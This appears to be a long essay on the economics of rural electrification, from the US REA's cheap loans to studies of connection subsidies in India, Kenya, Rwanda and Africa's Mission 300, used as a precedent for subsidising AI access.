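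The lighter, cheaper lines did well in their first serious test, an ice storm in eastern Iowa in the winter of 1938. The storm brought down more than 5,000 telephone poles but snapped only one pole on the REA-financed lines. Another 17 miles of poles on those lines fell over, but crews could put them back up.

Kitchens and Fishback's typical project had a $230,000 loan, 800 customers and a line that cost $920 a mile. At 3 percent interest over 25 years, the loan payments would be about $13,200 a year, or $1.38 a month per customer. The table shows the monthly payment per customer for more expensive lines and loans.

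| Cost of line | Interest rate | Loan payment per customer per month |
|---|---|---|
| $920 a mile | 3% | $1.38 |
| $920 a mile | 6% | $1.87 |
| $2,000 a mile | 3% | $2.99 |
| $2,000 a mile | 6% | $4.07 |

The cheaper line saves a customer $2.20 of the $4.07 monthly cost, and the cheaper loan saves $1.08. The $2,000 figure came from the power companies and may have been too high, but at $1,500 a mile the line still saves more than the loan, $1.18 compared with 81 cents. So better engineering did more than cheap credit to make rural service affordable. The government paid for much of that engineering, because the designers were on the REA's staff, but it had to pay for each design only once.

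(At the REA's target price of one cent per kilowatt-hour, wholesale power for a family using 50 kilowatt-hours a month cost about 50 cents, much less than the loan payment. The agency's statement that power made up three-quarters of borrowers' costs therefore can't include their loan payments, at least for customers who used this little.)

### What the subsidy was worth

The REA's borrowers repaid what they owed, but the low interest was still a subsidy. Economists usually measure such a subsidy as the amount lent minus what the repayments were worth when the loan was made. The government lent $230,000 in return for $13,200 a year for 25 years. A lender who could earn 5 percent elsewhere would have paid about $186,000 up front for those repayments, and one who could earn 6 percent would have paid about $169,000. The subsidy was therefore about $44,000 to $61,000, or 19 to 27 percent of the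 loan. That is $55 to $76 per customer, about the price of wiring a house.

Kitchens and Fishback estimate that the interest subsidy was worth 18 to 26 percent of the loan. Their detailed calculation uses monthly payments and the 5 percent rate that farmers paid on mortgages, and gives 18.9 percent. The high end uses a 6 percent rate from Harry Slattery, who ran the REA at the time. Either rate may be too low, since a new cooperative with no assets or experience might not have found a private lender at all.

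The cost to taxpayers was much smaller than the benefit to farmers. The Treasury lent at roughly the rate it paid to borrow, so its only costs were bad loans and the agency's staff. At the end of 1942, 0.7 percent of borrowers were behind on principal and 3 percent were behind on interest, while more than half were ahead of schedule. In 1960 fewer than 1 percent of loans were over 30 days late. The war probably helped, because it raised farm incomes and left cooperatives with few materials to buy. Other federal lenders of the period did worse. The Home Owners' Loan Corporation, which refinanced mortgages, foreclosed on a fifth of its loans. The Bureau of Reclamation charged irrigation districts no interest and eventually forgave the principal on many projects.

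The subsidy grew after 1944, when Congress cut the rate to a flat 2 percent on both old and new loans and allowed 35 years for repayment. The yearly payment on a new loan of $230,000 fell to about $9,200. Measured against a market rate of 5 or 6 percent, the subsidy was worth between 34 and 42 percent of the loan. Interest rates were low in the 1940s, so 4 percent might be a fairer benchmark, which would put the subsidy at 25 percent of the loan.

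The 2 percent rate lasted until the 1970s, by which time nearly every farm had electricity. The Treasury was then paying around 6 percent on long-term bonds, so a 35-year loan at 2 percent cost taxpayers about 42 cents for every dollar lent. In December 1972 the Department of Agriculture announced that new loans would carry 5 percent interest, and more than 3,000 people wrote to complain.

The REA's first decade therefore supports the second premise well. Its later history is a reason for caution about the word "staged", because the subsidy became more generous as the need for it shrank.

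### Lines, connections, wiring and electricity

Later programmes went further than cheap loans. They could pay for four things: capital (the poles, wires and transformers), the connection charge (what a household pays to join a line that already runs nearby), house wiring (everything past the meter) and continuing consumption (the electricity used each month).

| Programme | Lines | Connection charge | House wiring | Electricity used |
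|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, REA, from 1935 | cheap loans | $5 membership | five-year loans | members paid the full cost |
| South Africa, from the early 1990s | state utility, later the government | free or nearly free | basic board with sockets | 50 free kWh a month for poor households from 2003 |
| Brazil, Luz para Todos, from 2003 | mostly public and industry funds | free | free basic kit | discounts for poor households |
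| Kenya, Last Mile, from 2015 | government and development banks | cut from 35,000 to 15,000 shillings | mostly left to the household | lower rate for small users |
| India, Saubhagya, from 2017 | mostly government grants | free for poor households | one light point and a socket | low household rates in many states |

South Africa's programme began as apartheid ended. The state utility, Eskom, at first paid for it out of its own revenue, and so with its existing customers' money. It installed prepayment meters, which cut off the supply when the credit runs out, and many homes got a "ready board", a small panel with sockets and a light that needs no other wiring. Brazil's Luz para Todos ("Light for All") got much of its money from charges on other people's electricity bills. Its free kit of lights and sockets spared households the cost of wiring, which had kept American tenant families without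 electricity.

India's Saubhagya scheme concentrated on the connection charge. Burgess, Greenstone and colleagues (2020) report in *The Consequences of Treating Electricity as a Right* that in Bihar the scheme waived the charge for people below the poverty line and set a nominal fee for everyone else. The government was supposed to reimburse the utilities, but the money sometimes arrived late.

Kenya's Last Mile programme targeted unconnected households close to existing power lines and let them pay in instalments. A lower charge doesn't guarantee that people will connect. Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2017), in *The economics of rural electrification*, found that a 57 percent price cut raised take-up by less than 25 percentage points. They also found that contractors for Kenya's rural electrification agency installed 21.3 percent fewer poles than they had budgeted for. An American cooperative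 had good reason to count its poles, because its members would be paying for them for 25 years. No one locally has as much reason to check when a distant government pays for the line.

Lines, connections and wiring are mostly one-off costs, whereas a subsidy for consumption continues for as long as people use electricity. Suppose a government gives each poor household 50 free kilowatt-hours a month. At about 7 cents each, which is what Bihar's utilities pay for power, that comes to $42 a year. Over 25 years, discounted at 5 percent, it is worth about $590. This is more than the $409 that it cost to connect a rural Kenyan household when six neighbours joined together. The free power also costs more if the programme succeeds and people who once used 20 kilowatt-hours start using all 50. (A token floor would be a subsidy of this recurring kind.)

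### Cross-subsidies and lifeline tariffs

Governments often prefer to keep consumption subsidies out of their budgets, so they use cross-subsidies, charging some customers, such as factories or city households, more for electricity so that poor or rural households can pay less. This avoids raising taxes, but if a factory passes on its higher electricity bill in its prices, poor households bear part of the cost when they buy its goods.

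A cross-subsidy also needs enough customers who can afford to pay more than their power costs. Burgess and colleagues compared prices in the largest countries in each income group. In the high-income countries, households paid an average of 18.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, while the power itself cost 6.6 cents, including what was lost in delivery. In the low-income countries, households paid 3.6 cents for power that cost 7.8 cents. Even the highest household rates there were below what the utility paid for power, so it lost money on heavy users as well as light ones and had no surplus to subsidise anyone.

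The usual way to help poor customers is a lifeline tariff, which makes the first units of electricity each month cheap. Burgess and colleagues studied 30 utilities in 16 countries and found that nearly all charged less for the first few kilowatt-hours. In low-income countries the price rose almost fourfold from the first units to the last, compared with one and a half times in high-income countries.

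How much of a subsidy reaches the poor depends on its design. Suppose, roughly as in Bihar, that power costs 7 cents per kilowatt-hour and households pay 4. If the low price applies to every kilowatt-hour, a poor family using 30 a month receives a subsidy of 90 cents, while a richer family using 200 receives $6. If it applies only to the first 50, the poor family still receives 90 cents but the richer one receives $1.50. Limiting the low price to households that use less than 50 in total would exclude the richer family, but also a large poor family sharing one meter.

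None of these designs helps families without a connection. In low-income countries, only about 35 percent of people were on the grid when Burgess and colleagues wrote, and the rest were presumably poorer on average. A consumption subsidy there can easily move tax money from people without electricity to people who have it. This is a good reason to pay for connections first.

Thresholds also tend to rise. In 2015 Delhi's government halved the price of electricity for households using less than 400 kilowatt-hours a month, around four times what the average electrified household in a low-income country uses. More than 80 percent of the city's households qualified. In 2019 the government made electricity free for households using less than 200. A subsidy that most households receive is popular and therefore hard to withdraw, but it isn't well aimed at the poor.

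### When customers don't pay

Utilities in Bihar lose money through heat loss, theft, and unbilled or unpaid electricity, as well as low official prices. Based on 2018 figures from Burgess and colleagues, a utility buys 100 kilowatt-hours for $6.80. About 10 are lost as heat, and another 20 go to illegal connections or are never billed. Customers are billed for the remaining 70 but pay for only about 60, at roughly 3.8 cents each. The utility therefore collects $2.30, a third of what it spent. Government subsidies would raise this to $5.80 if they arrived promptly and in full, still leaving a loss of $1, not counting the cost of the lines.

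Burgess and colleagues think this starts with a social norm, the belief that everyone deserves electricity whether or not they pay for it. Because of the norm, politicians keep prices low and officials tolerate theft and unpaid bills. The utility then loses money on every unit, and eventually the government can't or won't cover the losses. A public utility isn't allowed to close, so it sells less by switching off whole areas for part of the day. People who pay lose power too, so they have less reason to keep paying.

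The strongest evidence is that payment and supply were not linked. Burgess and colleagues studied 172 feeders, the branches of the grid that each serve about 2,500 customers, in rural areas and small towns in Bihar. The average feeder had power for 17 hours a day, and its customers paid 38 percent of what its electricity was worth at official prices. Areas that paid in full got slightly fewer hours than areas that paid nothing. India's coal plants were running at 55 percent of capacity at the time, so the blackouts weren't due to a shortage of power stations.

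Rationing hurts some customers much more than others. A family with two light bulbs loses little if the power is off for seven hours, as long as some of those hours are in daylight. A metal workshop may have to keep using hand tools, even though its owner would pay the full price for a steady supply. The utility can't easily provide that supply, because the workshop shares its wires with neighbours who don't pay.

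The losses can also become large enough to threaten public finances. India's central government spent $42 billion in 2016 and 2017 to rescue states from their utilities' debts, after earlier bailouts in 2002 and 2011. In Pakistan, the power sector's accumulated debt reached almost 4 percent of GDP.

The argument's weakest claim is that a belief in rights is the cause. Burgess and colleagues cite a survey of 7,071 households in Bihar as evidence that people see electricity as a right. In it, 76 percent thought a penalty for paying late was unlikely, and 78 percent thought the same about an illegal connection. But these answers are about enforcement, and someone who thinks electricity is an ordinary product but knows that nobody will cut them off would answer the same way. Burgess and colleagues also note that poor households in Bihar spend nearly three times as much on mobile phones as on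 electricity, which suggests that they could pay more. That also fits the simpler explanation of weak enforcement, since a phone company stops the service when the money runs out.

The poor are not to blame for most of the unpaid bills either. Large customers in the Bihar data were about as likely as small ones to leave a bill unpaid. Households using more than 100 kilowatt-hours a month were a small minority but accounted for over half of the uncollected money. A government could therefore give poor families a cheap allowance and still collect from everyone else. Burgess, Greenstone and colleagues accept this. *Electricity is not a right*, their 2019 policy brief, describes the task as getting "lifeline amounts" to the poor without causing the market to fail. They suggest smaller subsidies, better incentives for bill collectors, and technology that can cut off individuals who don't pay.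 The 2020 paper adds direct cash payments to the poor.

American history is also evidence against the idea that a right to electricity must lead to blackouts. In the debate over the 1944 act, Congress made clear that it intended all of rural America to have electricity, and farmers kept paying their bills. They had a right to a connection at a fair price, not to free power. Farmers also owned the cooperatives that supplied them, so anyone who didn't pay was taking money from their neighbours. Burgess and colleagues themselves mention the cooperatives as a model, along with rural China and South Korea, where some communities hired local farmers to collect bills.

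The same researchers tried to repair the link between payment and supply in a randomised experiment with Bihar's two utilities from late 2014 to early 2018 (Burgess, Greenstone and colleagues, 2023, *Electricity Supply and Economic Growth*). On randomly chosen feeders, the utilities gave more hours of power to areas that paid more of what they owed. The best-paying areas could get up to 12 more hours a day than the worst, and the utilities advertised the scheme with posters and street plays. Revenue rose only slightly, and the increase was too small to distinguish from chance.

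The utilities hardly applied the rule, so the experiment doesn't show that incentives fail. When a feeder was due one more hour of power under the rule, it got about 12 more minutes, and customers could see that paying brought them little. Even with perfect enforcement, one family's payment would barely change the average for its feeder. The experiment shows how hard it is for a utility to turn off the power to people who are used to having it.

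Private ownership hasn't reliably reduced losses either. Delhi privatised its distribution in 2002 and losses fell very quickly, but Odisha, which privatised earlier, was still losing as much as 34 percent of its power in 2018. Rationing can also have some benefit. Many Indian farmers use cheap electricity to pump groundwater. According to a summary on the economics site VoxDev of work by Ryan and Sudarshan, two of the same researchers, rationing keeps farmers' water use close to the efficient level on average, although it also lowers farm productivity.

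The argument is strongest against consumption subsidies that have no limit and no enforcement. It gives little reason to avoid paying for lines, connections or wiring, except that each new customer adds to the losses if the utility sells power below cost.

### Mission 300

The largest current test of public finance for electrification is Mission 300, which the World Bank and the African Development Bank launched in 2024 to connect 300 million people in Africa by 2030. According to a UN report covered in Xinhua's *655 mln people worldwide still live without electricity* (2026), 655 million people worldwide had no electricity in 2024, over 560 million of them in sub-Saharan Africa, where electrification must go three times as fast to reach everyone by 2030.

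In June 2026 the banks announced that they had reached more than 50 million people in 40 countries. The World Bank's *Under Mission 300, A New Way of Doing Business* (2026) reports 7.5 million of them in Tanzania, where the pace is five times what it was, and 4.6 million in Ethiopia, where reforms made grid connections cheaper. Private companies led the work that reached another 4.5 million in Nigeria. The two banks have committed nearly $15 billion and attracted about $4.5 billion from co-financiers, and other development partners have pledged more than $7 billion for Africa's energy sector. The money comes as grants, guarantees and cheap loans, partly to draw private firms into places they had considered too costly to serve.

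The 50 million figure is a poor measure of what the initiative itself has added, because many of the people counted would have got electricity without it. Xinhua's *Over 50 mln Africans connected to electricity under continental power access program* (2026) reports that the count starts in July 2023 and includes projects the banks had approved before Mission 300 existed. The banks argue, reasonably, that large projects take years to deliver and that new ones alone couldn't meet the target.

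The target also looks very ambitious. Fifty million people in three years is about 17 million a year, and reaching the remaining 250 million by the end of 2030 would take about 55 million a year. The pace has nearly doubled since the start, and *A record number of people in Africa gained electricity access in 2025* (Cozzi, Wetzel and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the wider trend is upwards, but the pace would still have to rise much further.

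Money may be the tighter limit. The $19.5 billion from the banks and their co-financiers comes to $65 for each of the 300 million people, or $325 for a household of five. That is less than the cheapest group connection in the Kenyan study, and some of it has to pay for power stations and long-distance lines. Small solar systems cost less than a grid connection and count towards the 300 million, so the target could still be met, but the banks will probably need much more money or have to settle for more basic service. Pledges are an uncertain source. The United Nations' *Energy Compacts Annual Progress Report 2026* (2026), which covers a separate scheme for all kinds of energy projects, counts $389 billion raised or spent since 2021, about a quarter of the $1.6 trillion pledged for the decade.

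Mission 300 also differs from the REA in who will owe the money. An REA cooperative charged its members enough to cover its costs, so each new customer helped to repay the loan. Many African utilities sell power for less than they pay for it, so each new customer adds to their losses. Burgess and colleagues found that, across 142 countries between 1990 and 2014, the share of power that went unbilled peaked at about 25 percent where roughly 40 percent of people had electricity, then fell as countries approached full access. By late June 2026, governments that had joined Mission 300 had drawn up 36 national plans meant to fix problems like this. If they can't raise prices or collect more of what customers owe, they will have to keep paying for the new connections long after the lines are built.

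## Whether a connection by itself raised incomes

The third premise of the precedent argument is that the people a programme connects gain from the connection. If electricity helps them to earn more, the utility also recovers the cost of the power line more easily. Evidence from outside the United States is sharply divided on whether connections raise incomes. In South Africa, electricity appears to have more than doubled the share of rural women with jobs. In Kenya, households that received a free connection were no better off nearly three years later than similar households that had not received one.

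### Why connected places look richer

People with electricity are usually richer than people without it, but some of them have electricity because they are richer. In western Kenya, households that had paid for a connection owned more land, more livestock and better-built houses than their unconnected neighbours. A researcher who compared the two groups' incomes would therefore mistake the effects of existing wealth for effects of electricity.

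Governments create the same problem when they choose where to build. *Does Household Electrification Supercharge Economic Development?*, a review by Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2019), gives two examples. A ruling party may send power lines to the districts that support it, and build new roads and clinics there too. Planners may also favour a district where a new industry is about to open. In both cases incomes would have risen without the electricity.

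A simple comparison can also understate the benefit of electricity. India's national programme paid for lines in two waves of districts. According to *Out of the darkness and into the light?* (Burlig and Preonas, 2022), people in the first-wave districts spent an average of 870 rupees a month before the programme began, compared with 988 in the second wave. Comparing the two groups a few years later could have made electricity look harmful, because people in the first-wave districts already spent less.

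To avoid these errors, a researcher has to find places that got electricity for a reason unrelated to their prospects. Studies of South Africa, Brazil, India and Kenya each relied on a different reason.

### Steep land in South Africa and a simulated grid in Brazil

Taryn Dinkelman's 2011 study used the slope of the land to estimate how electricity affected women's employment in rural South Africa. Between 1994 and 1999 the country's electrification programme aimed to connect 2.5 million households, and the share of rural homes with electricity rose from 12 to 46 percent. Lines cost more to build on steep ground, so flat communities were more likely to get them. If slope affects women's employment only through electricity, any difference in employment between flat and steep communities must be due to electricity.

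Economists call this method instrumental variables. Suppose 30 percent of flat communities get power and 20 percent of steep ones do, and women's employment rises by one percentage point more in the flat communities. Electricity reached ten more communities in every hundred on flat land, so it must have raised employment by about ten points in those ten to produce a one-point difference overall.

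Dinkelman estimated that electricity raised women's employment by 9 to 9.5 percentage points in communities where only about 7 percent of women had jobs beforehand. The usual explanation is that electricity shortens housework and so gives women time for paid work. Burlig and Preonas point out that her estimates also imply that men's earnings would double if a whole community got power.

The method multiplies errors as well as effects. In the example, if flat communities also got better roads that raised employment by half a point, the calculation would wrongly add five points to the estimated effect of electricity. This is a concern in South Africa because Nelson Mandela's new government was investing in many kinds of public works in the same poor communities. Dinkelman checked for such problems. But Lee and colleagues report that Bensch, Götz and Peters later found a link between slope and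 employment even in areas without electricity, and evidence that slope had influenced where roads went. Some of the gain is therefore probably due to roads, and the effect of electricity could be much smaller than nine points.

Lipscomb, Mobarak and Barham (2013) studied Brazilian counties between 1960 and 2000. They simulated how the grid would have grown if planners had considered only geography and cost, then used the simulation to predict when each county would get power. This removes the influence of politicians and of planners who favoured counties they expected to grow. They found that electrification led to large gains in house values and in the Human Development Index, a United Nations score that combines income, schooling and life expectancy.

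These gains came from much more than household connections. Brazil's transmission network grew from 2,359 kilometres in 1950 to 167,443 in 2000, and the country built power stations to supply it. Homes, factories, schools and clinics all got electricity. The study is good evidence that electrifying a whole region over forty years can make it richer, but weak evidence about what a basic connection alone does for a poor family.

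### India's 300-person rule

Burlig and Preonas had a cleaner comparison, because the programme's first wave covered only villages with a settlement of at least 300 people. A village of 305 people is very similar to one of 295, except that it could get the new lines. They compared more than 10,000 villages close to the cutoff, using only those with a single settlement so that the village's population was also the settlement's. To study villages of every size, they also compared first-wave districts with the rest of rural India over time.

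In first-wave districts, the programme connected about one in seven of the households that had lacked power. The average household, including those still without power, used 4 more kilowatt-hours a month. People bought lights and fans but, as far as the data show, few additional televisions or refrigerators.

Three to five years later, people in the villages that qualified weren't spending noticeably more. Economists often measure living standards by spending because poor households' incomes are hard to record. At the cutoff, spending per person was 5 rupees a month lower in the qualifying villages, out of about 1,365. The study's results rule out an increase of more than 2 percent, and the comparison of districts rules out one of more than 8 percent.

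Those figures understate what electricity does for a household that gets it, because most households in the qualifying villages either already had it or still didn't. Burlig and Preonas scaled their results up to estimate the effect of electrifying everyone. In small villages, with a median of 1,043 people, they ruled out an increase in spending of more than 30 percent. In larger villages, with a median of 2,076, their best estimate was that spending nearly doubled, but the margin of error ran from a 40 percent fall to more than a tripling.

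Two other results make it more believable that the larger villages gained. In the 90 districts where the programme reached at least 60 percent of villages, spending in the larger villages rose by 9 percent, which is unlikely to be due to chance. In villages of more than 3,000 people, the number of businesses grew by about 10 percent, while small villages showed no such growth.

Village size also affects the cost per household. The programme allowed 1.8 million rupees for each village and another 2,200 for each household. The table divides the village's cost among its households, assuming five people in each, and adds two estimates of whether the investment pays off over 20 years. One uses changes in people's spending. The other uses the value of the electricity they consumed to calculate a rate of return, which planners usually want to be at least 10 to 12 percent.

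| People in village | Cost per household (rupees) | Chance that extra spending exceeds the cost | Rate of return based on electricity used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 32,200 | 18 to 27% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 11,200 | 9% | 13% |
| 2,000 | 6,700 | 91% | 33% |

Both methods show that electrifying the smallest villages loses money and that electrifying the larger ones is a good investment. Their results differ for a village of 1,000, where people use just enough electricity to justify the cost but there is little sign that they become richer. This may be because a family can value light and a fan even if they don't raise its income.

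### Kenya's randomised prices

The most direct way to find out what a connection does is to assign connections at random. Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2019), in *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification*, came close by randomising the price. They chose 2,289 unconnected households in 150 communities in western Kenya that each already had a transformer. In a random half of the communities, households got a letter from the government's rural electrification agency offering a cheaper connection for eight weeks. The offer included a free ready board of the kind used in South Africa.

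| Price of a connection | Households | Share that accepted |
|---|---|---|
| free | 380 | about 95% |
| $171 | 379 | 23.7% |
| $284 | 380 | 7.1% |
| $398 (normal price) | 1,150 | 1.3% |

Nearly everyone wanted a free connection, but three-quarters of households turned one down at $171. Kenya's energy ministry had predicted much higher demand at that price and used that prediction to justify charging $171 in the Last Mile programme.

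The 478 connections in the experiment cost an average of $1,226 each, and the average fell as more neighbours joined. Each community had a fixed cost of about $2,450, plus about $1,000 for the first household and about $6.50 less for each further household than for the one before. If all 85 households in an average community had joined, the average would have been $739, still well above the $409 that Lee and Brewer's earlier study had estimated for six neighbours sharing a line. One reason may be that the experiment picked households at random, so they didn't usually live next door to each other.

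The prices people accepted also show how much they valued a connection. Lee and colleagues put the average at $147 per household, a fifth of the average cost of connecting everyone. They checked this against how much electricity people later used. By the second follow-up survey, newly connected households were using 10.8 kilowatt-hours a month, about a fifth of what customers on REA-financed lines used in 1939. At that level, a connection is worth between $98 and $293 over its lifetime, depending on how strongly people respond to the price of electricity. For a household that used 190 kilowatt-hours a month, the average in Nairobi, it would be worth at least $1,857, enough to justify the cost.

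Surveyors returned about 16 and 32 months after the connections. Households with electricity were more likely to own a television or an iron, and they spent about a dollar a month less on kerosene. But their assets, consumption, health and children's test scores did not detectably improve. An index of all the economic outcomes rose by 0.02 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.12 either way, so a large average gain is very unlikely. People worked somewhat more hours, but this could be chance given how many outcomes the study tested. They also said they were more satisfied with their lives, which may reflect a real benefit that the other measures missed or a wish to please the people who had subsidised their connection.

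### Why the results differ

The older studies mostly relied on geography and found large income gains. The newer ones used population cutoffs and random assignment, which need fewer assumptions, and mostly found small gains or none. Schooling results differ in the same way. An earlier study of Vietnam found that electricity gave girls an extra 0.9 years of school, while later studies of India and Kenya found no clear change in enrolment or test scores. So something other than electricity probably caused some of the gains in the older studies.

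The newer studies used better methods, but they also looked at smaller places, so the methods can't be the whole explanation. Burlig and Preonas note that the Kenyan communities had an average of 535 people. Studies that found large gains covered villages of about 1,200 people in the Philippines, communities of similar size in South Africa, counties in Brazil and entire states in India. Burlig and Preonas's own results also show larger gains in larger places, and differences between countries can't explain this because the results come from a single programme.

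The results also depend on which places are studied. Planners tend to electrify promising places first, so the places still without power are often the ones with the least to gain from it. The villages near India's 300-person cutoff are an extreme case. They were too small to support many shops or workshops, even with electricity, so we can't learn much from them about the larger places that got power decades earlier.

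Studies of households can also miss benefits that reach a whole community. VoxDev's *How communities benefit from rural electrification in Africa* (2025) argues that in much of Africa the biggest benefits may come from community services rather than home connections. The Kenyan experiment wasn't designed to detect this. Every community in it already had a transformer, usually because the government had connected a school, clinic or market, so households in both groups could use those services. The experiment therefore measured the effect of extending the wire the last few hundred metres to homes, not the effect of the grid reaching a community.

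Lee and colleagues surveyed another 1,328 households nearby to look for benefits to neighbours. They found none, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out modest ones. India's programme is better evidence on this point because it supplied shops, schools and clinics as well as homes, and it still did little for small villages.

### Credit, blackouts and inflated costs

Lack of cash was probably a large part of the reason for low demand among Kenyan households. When Lee and colleagues asked about a hypothetical offer of a connection for $171, 57.6 percent of households said they would accept, but only 27.2 percent did when told they would have six weeks to pay. The second figure is close to the 23.7 percent who accepted the real offer, which gave them eight weeks.

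When households were asked about a hypothetical payment plan with no deadline, their answers implied that they valued a connection at about $744 on average. Lee and colleagues say that this is still less than the average cost. It is less than the $1,226 they actually spent per connection, but slightly more than the $739 it would cost if everyone joined. So connecting whole communities would roughly break even if the answers were reliable, but they probably weren't. More than half of the households said they would accept a plan worth $915 in all, and roughly the same share said yes whether the terms were generous or harsh.

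Lack of credit also can't explain why families with free connections didn't become better off, unless they couldn't afford appliances, which is quite plausible. But companies in Kenya were selling home solar systems on credit at the time, and only 14 percent of the households without an offer had such a system by the follow-up surveys. This suggests that a lack of loans wasn't the only reason for weak demand for electricity.

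Kenyan service was also poor. Households waited an average of 188 days for power after filing their paperwork. Over 14 months, 29 of the 150 transformers had at least one long blackout, lasting four months on average. A family that expects such blackouts has little reason to buy an electric sewing machine. In India, Burlig and Preonas tested whether reliability mattered by looking only at districts with at least ten hours of power a day. Spending in larger villages rose more in these districts, but smaller villages still showed no gain. Reliable power seems to help where there are businesses to use it.

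Corruption and waste affected the cost of connections but not what people did with them. Kenyan contractors installed fewer poles than they had budgeted for and appear to have overcharged for labour and transport. In a small set of detailed invoices, transport bills were 33 percent higher than the distances justified. If waste made up 21 percent of the total cost, the same share as the missing poles, eliminating it would cut the cost of connecting everyone from $739 to about $580 per household, still about four times the $147 that people were willing to pay.

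Lee and colleagues estimated a best case with 30 years of growth, easy credit, no transformer failures, no delays and no waste. Each connection would then be worth $83 to $166 more than it cost. They left out the cost of the transformers, because the government had already paid for them. A typical one cost $21,820, or about $260 for each household in an average community. Including that full amount would turn the best case into a loss, but it would overstate the cost of connecting households, because the transformers also served schools and clinics.

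### Whether the gains come later

The strongest objection to the Kenyan and Indian studies is that they stopped too early. Auth, in *Studies show rural electrification has little near-term economic impact*, accepts their findings but argues that electricity changes a place over decades. She cites research on American counties that got electricity early and were still ahead many years after other counties had it too. Part of the reason is that people make decisions about schooling early in life. Electricity may create skilled jobs for women, but a woman of 40 can't easily go back to school to qualify for them. Her daughter can plan her schooling with those jobs in mind, so the gain appears a generation later.

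The Brazilian study supports this view, since it found large gains over forty years. But long studies are harder to interpret because nobody has randomly withheld electricity from a region for that long. They have to rely on historical data, and many things besides the power supply change over such a period.

The longest follow-up of a recent African programme is from Rwanda, where the share of households with electricity rose from 6 percent in 2009 to 54 percent in 2023. Masselus and colleagues (2024) returned to 41 communities up to ten years after they got power. Almost half of the households still had no connection. Connected households used little electricity and owned few appliances, and neither usage nor ownership had grown over time. A later version, *Adoption of electricity in rural Rwanda 10 years after connection* (2025), calls the complaint that earlier studies measured too early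 "legitimate criticism" and offers these results as an answer.

The Rwandan results are good evidence that gains did not build up steadily over the first decade. If families had been slowly finding profitable uses for electricity, they would have used more of it. The results don't rule out Auth's argument about generations, because a child who was five when the power came is only fifteen after ten years. Masselus and colleagues conclude that economic benefits can hardly justify grid extension in places like these, and that fairness is the better case for it.

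The African Development Bank evaluated the first phase of Kenya's Last Mile programme, which connected far more people than the experiment did. AE Africa's *Kenya's Last Mile Connectivity Project Shows Significant Positive Impacts* reported that two to three years after connection, households were still using little electricity, mainly for lighting and charging phones. The EastAfrican's *AfDB* (2023), reporting on the same evaluation, said the programme had yet to bring any economic benefits. Both reports can be right, since electric light can improve a family's life without raising its income.

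Lee and colleagues also began a third survey of their Kenyan households in October 2019, five years after the subsidies. In their plan for it, *The Economic and Social Impacts of Electrification* (2020), they gave more attention to how much schooling the children had completed. They wrote the plan before analysing the data, so it isn't evidence for either side, but it shows that they too thought the earlier surveys might have missed benefits to children.

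### A crop boom and the need for complements

Electricity raises a family's income only if the family has the other things it needs to use the power profitably, and most villages in the studies with disappointing results had few of them. To show that these things determine whether electricity raises incomes, a researcher would need to compare two sets of similar villages with electricity, only one of which suddenly got a new use for it.

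Fetter and Usmani (2020), in *Fracking, Farmers, and Rural Electrification in India*, found a case like this. Small farmers in the dry northwest of India grow guar, a bean whose seeds yield a gum that American oil and gas companies use to thicken the fluid they pump into rock when fracking. As fracking spread, the price of guar rose by nearly 1,000 percent between 2007 and 2012. The boom was unrelated to India's electrification programme but happened at almost the same time. Turning guar into gum is an industrial process that uses a lot of electricity.

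Fetter and Usmani used the same 300-person cutoff as Burlig and Preonas. They compared 7,655 villages with between 250 and 350 people, of which 148 were in the 23 districts that grew most of the guar. Qualifying for electricity had little or no effect on jobs outside those districts. Inside them, it moved an extra 5.5 percent of the population into non-farm work, or about 16 people in a village of 300. Non-farm work rose by about 70 percent as a result, and women accounted for more than half of the increase. The share of people working on farms fell by about the same amount, so at first people changed jobs and the total number of workers stayed the same.

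The effect lasted. By 2013 the guar villages that qualified had gained extra jobs in non-farm businesses equal to 9 percent of their population, although the margin of error was nearly as large as the estimate. Small guar-related businesses also became more common in districts that had both the boom and the new power lines.

Fetter and Usmani tested the objection that the guar districts were simply different from the rest of India. They picked other sets of districts at random from the same three states, 1,000 times, and calculated the effect for each set. Hardly any came close to the effect they found for the guar districts.

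The size of the effect is harder to believe. Burlig and Preonas found that, nationally, qualifying for the programme gave only about 4 percent of villages their first commercial power supply. If the figure was the same in the guar districts, and only those villages benefited, more people would have had to change jobs than lived in them. So either the programme did much more in the guar districts, perhaps by improving supplies that villages already had, or the estimate from 148 villages is too high. The guar study also measured jobs rather than incomes, although people presumably changed jobs because the new ones paid better. It is good evidence that complements matter, but it doesn't reliably show how much they matter.

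The Kenyan data are consistent with this. In their review, Lee and colleagues separated households willing to pay at least $171 for a connection from those that would take one only if it was free or very cheap. The first group, about a fifth of the sample, owned 83 percent more types of appliance after getting power, while the second owned no more than before. The first group also seemed to do better on employment, assets and health, but it was small and most of these differences could be due to chance.

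The households that would pay more earned about twice as much a month as the others, and were about twice as likely to have a bank account or a respondent who had been to secondary school. Yet when Lee and colleagues sorted households by an index of education, income and similar measures, the better-off ones didn't gain more. Willingness to pay may therefore reflect something that surveys don't usually record, such as ambition or a plan for a business.

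### Which version of the third premise survives

A connection by itself doesn't reliably raise incomes, at least in poor villages and in the first few years. The evidence supports a narrower version of the third premise, that people earn more from a connection when they already have a profitable use for electricity and can get the other things they need for it. The guar villages and India's larger villages both fit this version. One exception, mentioned by Lee and colleagues, is a study of the Tennessee Valley in which counties gained about as much whether or not they had any manufacturing at the start. But average income in the United States in 1935 was about eight times that of Kenya or India when their programmes began, so people in even the poorer American counties could more easily buy equipment.

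Lee and colleagues conclude that governments should supply complements along with electricity, and Auth suggests support for appliances and education. These proposals are sensible, but the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence that complements matter. No official planned the guar boom, and an electrification agency can't raise the price of a crop tenfold. The Kenyan experiment supplied one complement, the free ready board, but incomes didn't rise. Loans for machinery might work better, but none of these four studies tested them.

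Subsidised connections can also be defended without claiming that they raise incomes. Almost every Kenyan household that was offered a free connection accepted it, and people used the electricity for light and television and bought less kerosene. A government may think that everyone should have these benefits, but in the Kenyan villages they were worth much less than the connections cost, so the case for paying has to rest on fairness. Advocates of subsidised AI can make the same argument. If they also want to promise higher incomes, they need to show what people would do with the access.

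The conditional version also makes the fourth premise harder to defend. If people with savings, schooling or a business idea gain most, connecting everyone could widen the gap between them and their poorer neighbours. And a government that wanted the largest rise in income for its money would start with the bigger villages and leave the smallest and poorest until last.

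## Who kept the gains in the United States

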